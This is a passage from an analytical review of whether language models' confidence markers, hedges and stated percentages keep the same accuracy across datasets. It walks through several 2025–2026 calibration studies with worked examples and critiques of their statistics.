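The accuracy behind a marker can move when the model's use of it changes differently for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right half the time in both general knowledge and law. In general knowledge, it writes "fairly certain" in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and "likely" in 30% of both. Answers marked "fairly certain" are then right 67% of the time, and those marked "likely" 50% of the time. In law, the model uses each phrase at the same rate as before in right answers, but in wrong answers it writes "fairly certain" 55% of the time and "likely" 20%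 of the time. Answers marked "fairly certain" are now right 52% of the time and those marked "likely" 60% of the time, so the order has reversed even though base accuracy is the same.

The paper gives no figures that would show whether this happens. Calculating marker accuracy requires counts of each marker among right and wrong answers, so those counts must have been available. Publishing them for each dataset would show how far likelihood ratios change. Until then, changed usage is a plausible inference from the low rank agreement.

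### Difficulty

Harder questions lower base accuracy, which lowers marker accuracy. Liu and colleagues argue that a gap in difficulty also changes the order of the markers, and so affects how well they transfer. Their evidence is the low rank agreement between GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. The agreement was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral-7B.

If anything, the comparison suggests the opposite. The same two models had average rank agreements of only 0.12 and 0.11 across all pairs of the seven main datasets. The order of the markers was therefore more stable between easy and hard mathematics than between datasets that usually differed in subject as well. The difference could be due to chance, since few markers appear often enough in a set of 500 problems to be ranked. Isolating the effect of difficulty would also have required a second mathematics dataset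 as easy as GSM8K.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of stated percentages because the difficulty changes while the topic and format stay the same. It tested 11 models on a task called LifeEval. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability.

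With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their actual probability of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The probability of success rose by 82 points, while confidence rose by only 46. If the phrases a model uses to express confidence also change too little with difficulty, answers given with the same phrase will be correct less often on hard questions than on easy ones.

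Models differed greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence adjusts fully and 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. Five reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17, while six chat models averaged 0.73. Two of the chat models were also in the 2025 marker study. GPT-4o, which scored 0.60 on this scale, had steadier markers there than Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.94. This fits the idea that insensitivity to difficulty makes markers unstable, but two models are too few to establish it.

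People show a similar pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people answering general-knowledge questions were overconfident when fewer than about 75% of their answers were right, and underconfident when more were. According to Michael and colleagues, the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. When questions get harder, accuracy falls, but confidence falls only as far as the person notices the difficulty. The gap between confidence and accuracy then widens even if the person has no motive to sound confident.

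LifeEval makes difficulty unusually easy to notice, because a margin of one year is harder to hit than one of 20. In most fields a model has to recognise a hard question from its content. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest tasks, but that their difficulty ratings on the rest barely tracked their success rate. Adding a red herring did the most damage on problems the model had judged easy. Models may therefore adjust their confidence less on ordinary questions than they did on LifeEval.

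### Mixed subject matter

Liu and colleagues also argue that a marker table transfers less well when a dataset covers many subjects. Their evidence is the in-distribution calibration error, averaged over the seven models.

| Dataset | Paper's description | Calibration error (points) | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multi-domain | 15.97 | 14,041 |
| StrategyQA | multi-domain | 14.42 | 229 |
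| CaseHOLD | law | 9.53 | 2,099 |
| GSM8K | mathematics | 6.68 | 1,319 |
| MedMCQA | medicine | 6.25 | 2,422 |

The two multi-domain datasets have the highest errors, but it isn't clear why diversity alone would cause this. Suppose "likely" is right 90% of the time in physics and 50% of the time in law, and a dataset contains equal numbers of "likely" answers from each. If the questions used to build the marker table and the test questions are random samples of the same mixture, "likely" will be right about 70% of the time in both. The table would be wrong for both subjects, but the measured error would be close to zero. The measured error rises only if the mixture differs between the two sets of questions. MMLU probably has this problem, because most of the questions behind its marker table seem to come from other tests.

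StrategyQA's small test set could explain much of its error. If a model spread its answers evenly over ten markers, and each marker were right 70% of the time in both the questions used to build the table and the test questions, the true calibration error would be zero. Sampling error alone would still produce a measured error of about 8 points on StrategyQA, compared with less than 3 on MedMCQA. With five markers, the figures would be about 6 and 2. So the size of the test set could account for roughly half to two thirds of the 8-point difference in error between these datasets.

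CaseHOLD covers only law but has a higher error than the other two single-subject datasets. How it was split may have contributed, because Liu and colleagues used the first 80% of the file for the marker table and the rest for testing. If the file is ordered, for example by date or type of case, the two parts differ in content.

The table also omits two datasets, BoolQ and CSQA. The average error over all seven datasets was 8.17 points, which implies an average of about 2.2 points for these two. Both cover a broad range of topics, so their low errors are evidence against the diversity explanation.

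Mixed content can still mislead a reader about a single subject. In the physics and law example, someone with a legal question would read "likely" as 70% when the correct figure was 50%. This can happen even when the average error on a broad dataset is low.

### Answer format

Because guessing succeeds more often on yes-or-no questions than on multiple-choice ones, marker accuracy can change with the format even if the model's knowledge stays the same. In a simple model of this effect, the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions on which it uses a marker and guesses on the rest. With m options, marker accuracy is

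$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

Suppose a model knows the answer to 90% of the questions it marks "certain" and 30% of those it marks "possibly".

| Marker | Yes or no | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| "certain" (k = 0.9) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| "possibly" (k = 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The question format changes the accuracy of answers marked "possibly" by 21 points but of those marked "certain" by only 3, because the model guesses more often when it hedges. The two markers are also closer in accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but their order stays the same. Guessing is therefore another cause that changes the values in a marker table but doesn't explain the low rank agreement.

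The effect of question format is a matter of arithmetic, but nobody has yet measured how much of the instability in the 2025 study comes from it. The study's datasets don't allow a separate estimate because format overlaps with subject. All the yes-or-no questions are about general knowledge or mathematics, while medicine and law appear only as multiple choice. Asking the same questions in two formats would isolate the effect. GSM8K would suit this test because its problems already exist in numerical and yes-or-no versions.

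### Signals inside the model

A marker keeps its accuracy only if the model's choice of words depends on how likely its answer is to be right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this dependence inside three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). They studied stated percentages, but their findings suggest why phrases might also be unreliable.

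A language model processes text in layers, and its state after each layer is a list of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar used linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers fitted to predict some other quantity. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that never mentioned confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this probe's output correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the percentage the model would state when asked for its confidence.

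The weights of the accuracy probe and the confidence probe each define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The model's activations thus carried information about its chance of being right, but its stated confidence depended mostly on something else.

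Low similarity between two probes is weak evidence by itself, because different weighted sums can still give related predictions. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and refitted the confidence probe, which kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they instead removed the directions that best predicted confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%, so the two overlapped to some extent in certain layers.

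Miao and Ungar also compared two ways of asking for confidence. When the model only had to rate its chance of solving a problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to +0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to interference from problem-solving. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result shows that asking for both tasks changes the model's state, but not that reasoning causes the change.

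They used a technique called steering to test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes. They first asked the same questions with 11 instructions, ranging from very cautious to confident, and averaged the difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence responses. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the model was stating its confidence. On the same MMLU questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 48.5% without steering, 18.9% with the strongest negative steering and 88.3% with the strongest positive steering.

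A steering direction taken only from mathematics problems also worked on other datasets, to varying degrees. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, it raised Llama's average confidence from 6.0% to 76.5%, but Qwen's only from 52.7% to 64.3%. The direction for sounding confident carries over between subjects, at least in some models, but answers given with the same stated confidence may still be more accurate in one subject than in another.

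Finally, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, so that the stated percentage would match the predicted accuracy. On competition mathematics, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. It therefore fell by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, a wider range than the 4 to 7 that the paper reports. The experiment supports the claim that the models contain usable information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't normally reflect. But it covers only one dataset, so it doesn't rule out that the accuracy probe becomes unreliable on new subjects.

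Confidence and accuracy aren't completely separate, either. When the model stated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, stronger steering of confidence also reduced its accuracy. Larger models may link the two more closely, and Miao and Ungar didn't test any above 8 billion parameters. If phrases work like percentages in these small models, a weak link between confidence and accuracy would explain both why markers differ so little in accuracy and why their likelihood ratios might change. When a phrase depends mainly on a question's wording or subject, there is no reason to expect it to keep the same relation to right and wrong answers on other kinds of questions.

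### How people interpret probability words

People also interpret probability words differently depending on context. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) asked professional weather forecasters to judge the probability of medical events from statements with words such as "likely" or "rarely". In a second experiment, students judged pairs of forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was to begin with (its base rate). Both groups gave much higher probabilities for neutral and high terms, such as "possible" and "usually", when the event was common. Their judgments for low terms such as "rarely" changed much less. The students' judgments looked like an average of the word's own meaning and the base rate.

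Readers may therefore partly make the correction that Bayes' rule requires by taking "likely" to mean more in an easy field than in a hard one. Their correction would still differ from Bayes' rule, which applies the same change in odds to every marker, including those that express doubt. More importantly, readers need to know the base rate to make the correction. Most people have some idea of how common rain or a cold is, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a rare disease usually doesn't know how often the model answers such questions correctly.

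## Do markers track the model's internal confidence more steadily?

The accuracy of answers that use a given marker can change just because the questions get harder. Liu and Cohan therefore compared markers with the model's internal confidence, since a word like "likely" could consistently match the same level of confidence even when the accuracy of those answers changed.

Their results show that a marker's internal confidence is no steadier across datasets than its accuracy. The coefficient of variation for internal confidence averaged about 24% over the models, and Liu and colleagues found 23% for accuracy. The two studies used mostly different models and datasets, but both tested Llama-3.1-8B, where internal confidence varied more (40%) than accuracy (21%).

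### How the study worked

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets. The models were three of Google's Gemini models, three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two of Meta's Llama models. PopQA and SimpleQA contain questions with short factual answers, many of them obscure. SciQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU contain exam questions, and SelfAware mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a given response contains a made-up claim. AmbigNQ and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, and WNLI and SuperGLUE test language understanding.

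The prompt specified a brief answer that conveyed the model's uncertainty, with at most one marker per sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite extracted the markers and merged close variants, such as "possible" and "possibly".

Liu and Cohan turned off extended reasoning ("thinking mode"), or set it to the minimum in models where it can't be turned off, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their results therefore apply to answers given with little or no extended reasoning.

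To estimate internal confidence, they sampled 20 more responses to each question. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each sentence of the original answer was consistent with each new response. A consistent response scored 0, a contradictory one 1, and one that settled nothing either way 0.5. The internal confidence of model M in sentence s is 1 minus the average of these scores:

$$\text{conf}_M(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} x_k$$

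Suppose 14 of 20 responses support a sentence, 4 neither support nor contradict it, and 2 contradict it. The scores add up to 4, so the internal confidence is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. The judge model agreed with human annotators on 98% of 300 examples.

Marker internal confidence averages these values. If S_W is the set of sentences with marker W in the model's answers to dataset D, then

$$\text{MIC}(W, D, M) = \frac{1}{|S_W|}\sum_{s \in S_W}\text{conf}_M(s)$$

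### Errors within and across datasets

Liu and Cohan calculated these averages on one set of questions and used them to predict the model's internal confidence in individual sentences from another set. The error is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual confidence. They averaged it over markers, so a rare phrase counts as much as a common one.

This error isn't comparable with the calibration errors of 2025, because it is above zero even for a perfectly stable marker. Suppose "likely" appears in three sentences with internal confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, for an average of 0.70. If three new sentences have the same values, predicting 0.70 for each gives errors of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, an average of 0.20, even though the confidence behind the marker hasn't changed.

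The table gives the errors, together with the rank agreement discussed further below.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without no-hedge answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
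| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

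The error rose for every model when the dataset changed. The two columns also put rough limits on how far a typical marker's average moved. It moved by at least the difference between the two errors and at most the error on other datasets. That range is about 0.15 to 0.26 for GPT-5 and 0.02 to 0.13 for Qwen3-32B.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, but its markers aren't necessarily the most informative. The average internal confidence of its markers varied by only 8% within a dataset, compared with 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. If a model repeats nearly every answer in all 20 samples, each of its markers will have an internal confidence near 1. That value is easy to predict, but the choice of marker is then almost uninformative. Liu and Cohan describe the spread as 17% to 29% across models, but the lowest value in their table is 8%.

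Within each dataset, the distribution of smaller models' markers mostly formed one dominant cluster, while that of larger models' markers formed several clusters of similar size. A larger model may therefore have a few distinct levels of confidence, each with several interchangeable phrases.

### Does size help?

Liu and Cohan report that larger models in each family consistently had lower errors. This holds for Qwen3, where the error on other datasets fell steadily from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest. It doesn't hold for GPT-5, which had the same error as GPT-5 Nano (0.26) and a higher error than the middle size (0.19). The larger Llama model also had a lower error than the smaller one, but the two come from different releases.

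Across all the models, average accuracy correlated at −0.53 with error on other datasets and at 0.33 with rank agreement. The paper calls these correlations significant, but with 13 models a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that more capable models use markers more steadily is therefore weaker here than in the 2025 study, and GPT-5 is a clear exception.

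### One model's hedges on eleven datasets

For Qwen3-32B, the paper gives the internal confidence behind six common hedges on every dataset.

| Dataset | probably | likely | presumably | apparently | might | possibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| SelfAware | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
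| AmbigNQ | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| HaluEval | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| WNLI | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| MMLU | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| SciQ | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

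When the model uses "likely", its internal confidence averages 0.57 on SimpleQA and 0.96 on SciQ. Chance can't explain this gap. The standard deviation across sentences is 0.16 on SimpleQA and 0.10 on SciQ, so even ten sentences per dataset would give standard errors of only 0.05 and 0.03. This model's markers appeared in about 300 sentences per dataset on average.

Internal confidence also often depends more on the dataset than on the word. When Qwen3-32B writes "possibly" on SciQ, its internal confidence (0.86) is higher than when it writes "probably" on PopQA (0.66). On SelfAware, internal confidence is between 0.88 and 0.92 for all six hedges, so the choice of hedge conveys almost nothing about it.

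The model's internal confidence in sentences containing "possibly" ranges from 0.24 on HaluEval to 0.89 on SelfAware. A value below 0.5 means the new responses contradicted the sentence more often than they supported it. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so the model tends to write "possibly" there when it gives an answer it would usually reject. On SelfAware, it uses the word for answers it nearly always repeats.

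The values of these six hedges differ by 0.18 on average between two datasets, more than the model's overall error of 0.13 on other datasets. This is partly because the error includes answers with no hedge; without them, the error rises to 0.17. When calculating the errors, Liu and Cohan also left out datasets without separate training and test questions. They don't say which ones, so the errors may miss some of the largest shifts.

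### Does the order hold after all?

Eleven of the 13 models in the new study had a rank agreement of 0.68 or more, while the average in the 2025 study was 0.21. Taken at face value, the new study shows that models keep their markers in a consistent order across datasets, contrary to the 2025 study.

Much of the high agreement comes from no-hedge answers. When Liu and Cohan removed them, GPT-5 fell from 0.83 to 0.33 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03. The average fell from 0.73 to 0.39. Models are usually more confident when they don't hedge, so the no-hedge answer tends to rank first on every dataset, which raises the correlation even if the hedges themselves are in no stable order. If n hedges have a rank agreement of r, adding a marker that ranks first on both datasets changes it to

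$$1 - (1-r)\,\frac{n-1}{n+2}$$

With five hedges in unrelated order (r = 0), the agreement rises to 0.43. With ten, it rises to 0.25.

By the formula, some of the reported drops are also surprisingly large. The drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are about the size expected if two datasets typically shared only two hedges, in which case neither is much evidence about a wider vocabulary. Qwen3-32B used at least six hedges on every dataset, so no-hedge answers should have raised its agreement from 0.27 to 0.54 at most, but the paper reports 0.88. Fisher's method of averaging, which gives more weight to values near 1 and −1, may account for some of the difference, but Liu and Cohan don't explain the rest.

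Two models didn't follow the pattern. Qwen3-1.7B barely changed, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Llama's no-hedge answers must therefore have changed position from dataset to dataset while its hedges kept their order.

The six hedges in the Qwen3-32B table also rank more consistently across datasets than the model's hedges as a whole. The unweighted average of their rank correlations over all 55 pairs of datasets is about 0.66, compared with 0.27 for all the model's hedges. Most of the inconsistency among the six comes from SimpleQA, where "might" has the highest internal confidence and "likely" is in the lower half.

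Answers without hedges can't fully explain the conflict, because the 2025 study counted them too. But they probably meant something different there, since the 2025 prompt required a marker and leaving it out was a failure to follow the instruction. In 2026, a model could leave out the marker because its confidence was high.

Measurement error is another likely cause. With 100 uses, a marker that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 0.04 for accuracy. The standard error for internal confidence is mostly below 0.02 in the Qwen3-32B data, because internal confidence varies less from sentence to sentence. Two markers with similar values are therefore less likely to swap ranks by chance in the 2026 study. Merging close variants should also help, since it removes pairs of phrases with nearly the same meaning.

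The studies also differ in their models, tasks and averaging. Llama-3.1-8B appears in both, which allows a partial check. Its rank agreement was 0.11 for accuracy in the 2025 study and 0.46 for internal confidence in the 2026 study, so newer models don't account for the whole difference. Excluding answers that contain no hedge lowers the 2026 figure to 0.18.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both suggest that the order among hedges is weak for most models. The difference between hedging and not hedging seems to carry over better to a new dataset.

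### Telling the model that it knows itself

Liu and Cohan repeated the test on four models with a "metacognitive" prompt, which adds a sentence telling the model that it is highly aware of its own confidence and uncertainty. Earlier work had found that such prompts bring a model's hedges closer to what human readers take them to mean. Models still have plenty of room to improve on that standard. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the best current models at 0.5 to 0.7 on the scale of Yona and colleagues, where 0.5 means no relation.

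The prompt didn't make the markers more stable. The error on other datasets rose from 0.13 to 0.16 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.15 to 0.18 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.22 to 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stayed at 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. The markers also became more alike, as their spread within a dataset fell for all four models, most for Llama, from 29% to 13%. A prompt can thus make hedges sound more appropriate to people without making each hedge's meaning more stable.

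### What agreement between samples can miss

Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all give an answer with the same meaning. In a test on trivia questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that all three further samples supported the wrong answer in four of the nine errors made by a DeepSeek model and two of the eight made by Claude Sonnet.

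*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the questions, and those answers were wrong 48% of the time. The mid-sized model was less consistent but about equally accurate. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the models' tendency to pick certain answer positions. Liu and Cohan shuffled the options and report that the order did not affect their results.

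A marker with a steady internal confidence of 0.95 could therefore still accompany many wrong answers.

A more basic problem arises with sentences that claim very little. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the sentence received an internal confidence of 1.00. This could mean that every sample named Belgrade, or that every sample expressed the same doubt. In the second case, the model has no favoured answer, but the method still gives it the maximum score for consistency. The extraction step also picked up words that don't express confidence. It counted "often" as a hedge in GPT-5's statement that colder oceans are often more hostile to algae, where the word describes frequency.

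Thinking mode could change the results too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, changing nothing else. The models made fewer errors with thinking on, and the share of problems they got right in fewer than half of eight attempts fell from 37% to 14% on average. But in all ten comparisons, thinking made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On the competition problems of MATH-500, for example, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model. The remaining errors therefore look more like confident answers, and the marker values that Liu and Cohan measured may not hold for the same models with thinking on.

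### A second measure of internal confidence

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured internal confidence with token probabilities instead of repeated samples. They tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks, where the model picks one of a few options, and used the probability of the chosen option. Their "linguistic confidence" is a score from 0 to 10 that the model states, so the study doesn't test hedges directly.

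Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between the stated score and the internal probability for individual questions. When they compared averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.483. Averages can agree even if a model states 9 for every question in an easy task and 7 for every question in a hard one. Those scores follow the difficulty of the task but don't help anyone choose between two answers within it. The averages in the Qwen3-32B table could conceal the same problem.

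The strength of the link also depended on the dataset. On two tasks with free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with how much five sampled answers differed in meaning. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3, the correlation was 0.55 on TriviaQA but 0.01 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages.

Irrelevant changes to the prompt also affected the scores. In a test with three models, praise such as "Your last answer was perfect" raised the average score from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered its correlation with internal probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and nonsense sentences also raised the score and weakened the correlation. Asking the models to make their scores reflect their internal probabilities had no significant effect, much like the metacognitive prompt.

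Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" in which most of the information disappears because many different internal states end up as the same few high scores. A small test suggests that some of it survives. GPT-4.1 Nano answered each question 16 times, and a majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three labels ("very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain") raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. The test covered only one model, and Althoubi found no reliable gain over majority voting from seven confidence-weighted methods on eight other models.

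## Are hedges in the reasoning, or stated percentages, more dependable across datasets?

Besides a marker in the final answer, a single response can show how confident the model is through a stated percentage or through hedges in the reasoning, which many newer models write out before they answer. Neither signal needs a table built from answers already known to be right or wrong.

On the evidence so far, hedges in the reasoning and stated percentages both usually provide some help in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the dataset changes. But the accuracy of answers with a given hedge or percentage also changes, as it does for confidence markers.

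### Calibration and ranking

Ranking, unlike calibration, is about whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

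Harder questions can make calibration much worse without changing how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The imaginary model described earlier writes "fairly certain" in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, "possibly" in 10% and 40%, and no hedge in 30% of each. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer has the more confident wording in 54% of pairs and the same wording in 31%, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.31/2, or about 0.70. The AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are right overall. But a marker table built on questions the model gets right 90% of the time would have a calibration error of 55 points on questions it gets right 30% of the time.

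A good ranking is enough for deciding which answers to check first, but not for deciding whether an answer is safe to act on.

### Stated percentages

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that estimate uncertainty from a model's output alone. They tested four models on 500 questions from each of four datasets. The datasets included HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

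With one method, the model reasoned, answered and stated a percentage. With another, it expressed its confidence in words, which the researchers converted to numbers on a fixed scale. This comparison is fairer than the one by Liu and colleagues, which used graded answers only for the markers. The table shows averages over the four models, with calibration error in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Calibration error, percentages | Calibration error, markers | AUROC, percentages | AUROC, markers |
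|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 90% | 7.7 | 10.7 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 17.3 | 19.9 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 75% | 21.1 | 22.0 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 45% | 41.5 | 43.4 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The stated percentages ranked answers better on HotpotQA than on CoQA, but their calibration error was more than five times as high. If overconfidence accounts for the whole error, the average stated percentage fell from about 97 on CoQA to about 87 on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by 45 points.

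Markers did about 1 to 3 points worse than percentages on every dataset, though they had the higher AUROC in 5 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing words with numbers would therefore have done little to reduce the instability. Ranking performance also varied across datasets. For Qwen3-30B, the AUROC of the percentages ranged from 0.60 on CoQA to 0.79 on TruthfulQA.

Asking the model to list several possible answers and divide 100% among them helped more. The average calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 41.5 to about 21 points, and AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.79 on all four datasets. For the open-ended questions, the request included a "none of the above" option, so the model could assign some probability to answers it hadn't listed.

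Asking five times and combining the results also helped, but took five times the compute. Over the three open-ended datasets, it lowered the average error from 23.5 to 12.1 points for percentages and from 25.4 to 14.6 for markers. However, it can increase the error on easy questions. GPT-5-mini's error on CoQA rose from 1.0 to 10.8 points, probably because a few deviating samples lowered its confidence in answers that were nearly all correct.

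Ranking held up less well in two studies of reasoning models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence percentages that Qwen3-8B stated before they trained it to state confidence. On eight mathematics datasets, the model was right 59% of the time, with a calibration error of 34.4 points and an AUROC of 0.72. On eight datasets of general questions, it was right 45% of the time, with a calibration error of 46.9 points and an AUROC of 0.66.

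One reason is that such models express their confidence with only a few high numbers. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they mostly gave their wrong answers the same high values as their right ones.

The results were weaker still in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models on about 52,000 questions from medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. Stated confidence had an average calibration error of 27.9 points and an AUROC of 0.60. On the medical dataset, MedMCQA, accuracy barely rose with confidence for nearly all the methods tested. Even classifiers trained on graded answers from ten other datasets reached an average AUROC of at most 0.67, so improving how these models'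 answers are ranked on new datasets may be hard.

### Hedges on easier and harder questions

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasoning of two early-2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks of very different difficulty. Omni-MATH contains competition mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions from many fields.

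| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Calibration error of stated percentages (points) | Correlation of hedging with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | 20.1 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1, HLE | 8.6% | 78.1 | −0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | 29.0 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HLE | 9.2% | 84.6 | −0.04 |

The stated percentages changed little with difficulty. If overconfidence again accounts for the whole error, they were only 4 to 6 points lower on HLE, while accuracy was 60 to 64 points lower.

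Hedging in the reasoning changed more between datasets than stated percentages did. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured the share of sentences that contained at least one hedge from a fixed list. The median was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on HLE. A rise in hedging could therefore warn a user that a whole set of questions is hard for the model.

Hedging is less useful for identifying which individual answers are wrong. The correlations in the last column are all weak, and weakest on HLE. Part of the drop comes from low accuracy, since a correlation shrinks when nearly all answers are wrong. If hedging had separated right from wrong answers equally well on both benchmarks, the correlations for HLE would have been about −0.15 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.09 for Claude. The measured values are a little weaker, but the difference could be due to chance. The list of hedges also includes words such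 as "should", "often" and "rather", which frequently express no doubt.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also scored single words by dividing the accuracy of responses whose reasoning contained the word by overall accuracy. For "probably", this ratio stayed between 0.75 and 0.81 for both models on both benchmarks, even though responses with "probably" in the reasoning were right 52% to 57% of the time on Omni-MATH and about 7% of the time on HLE.

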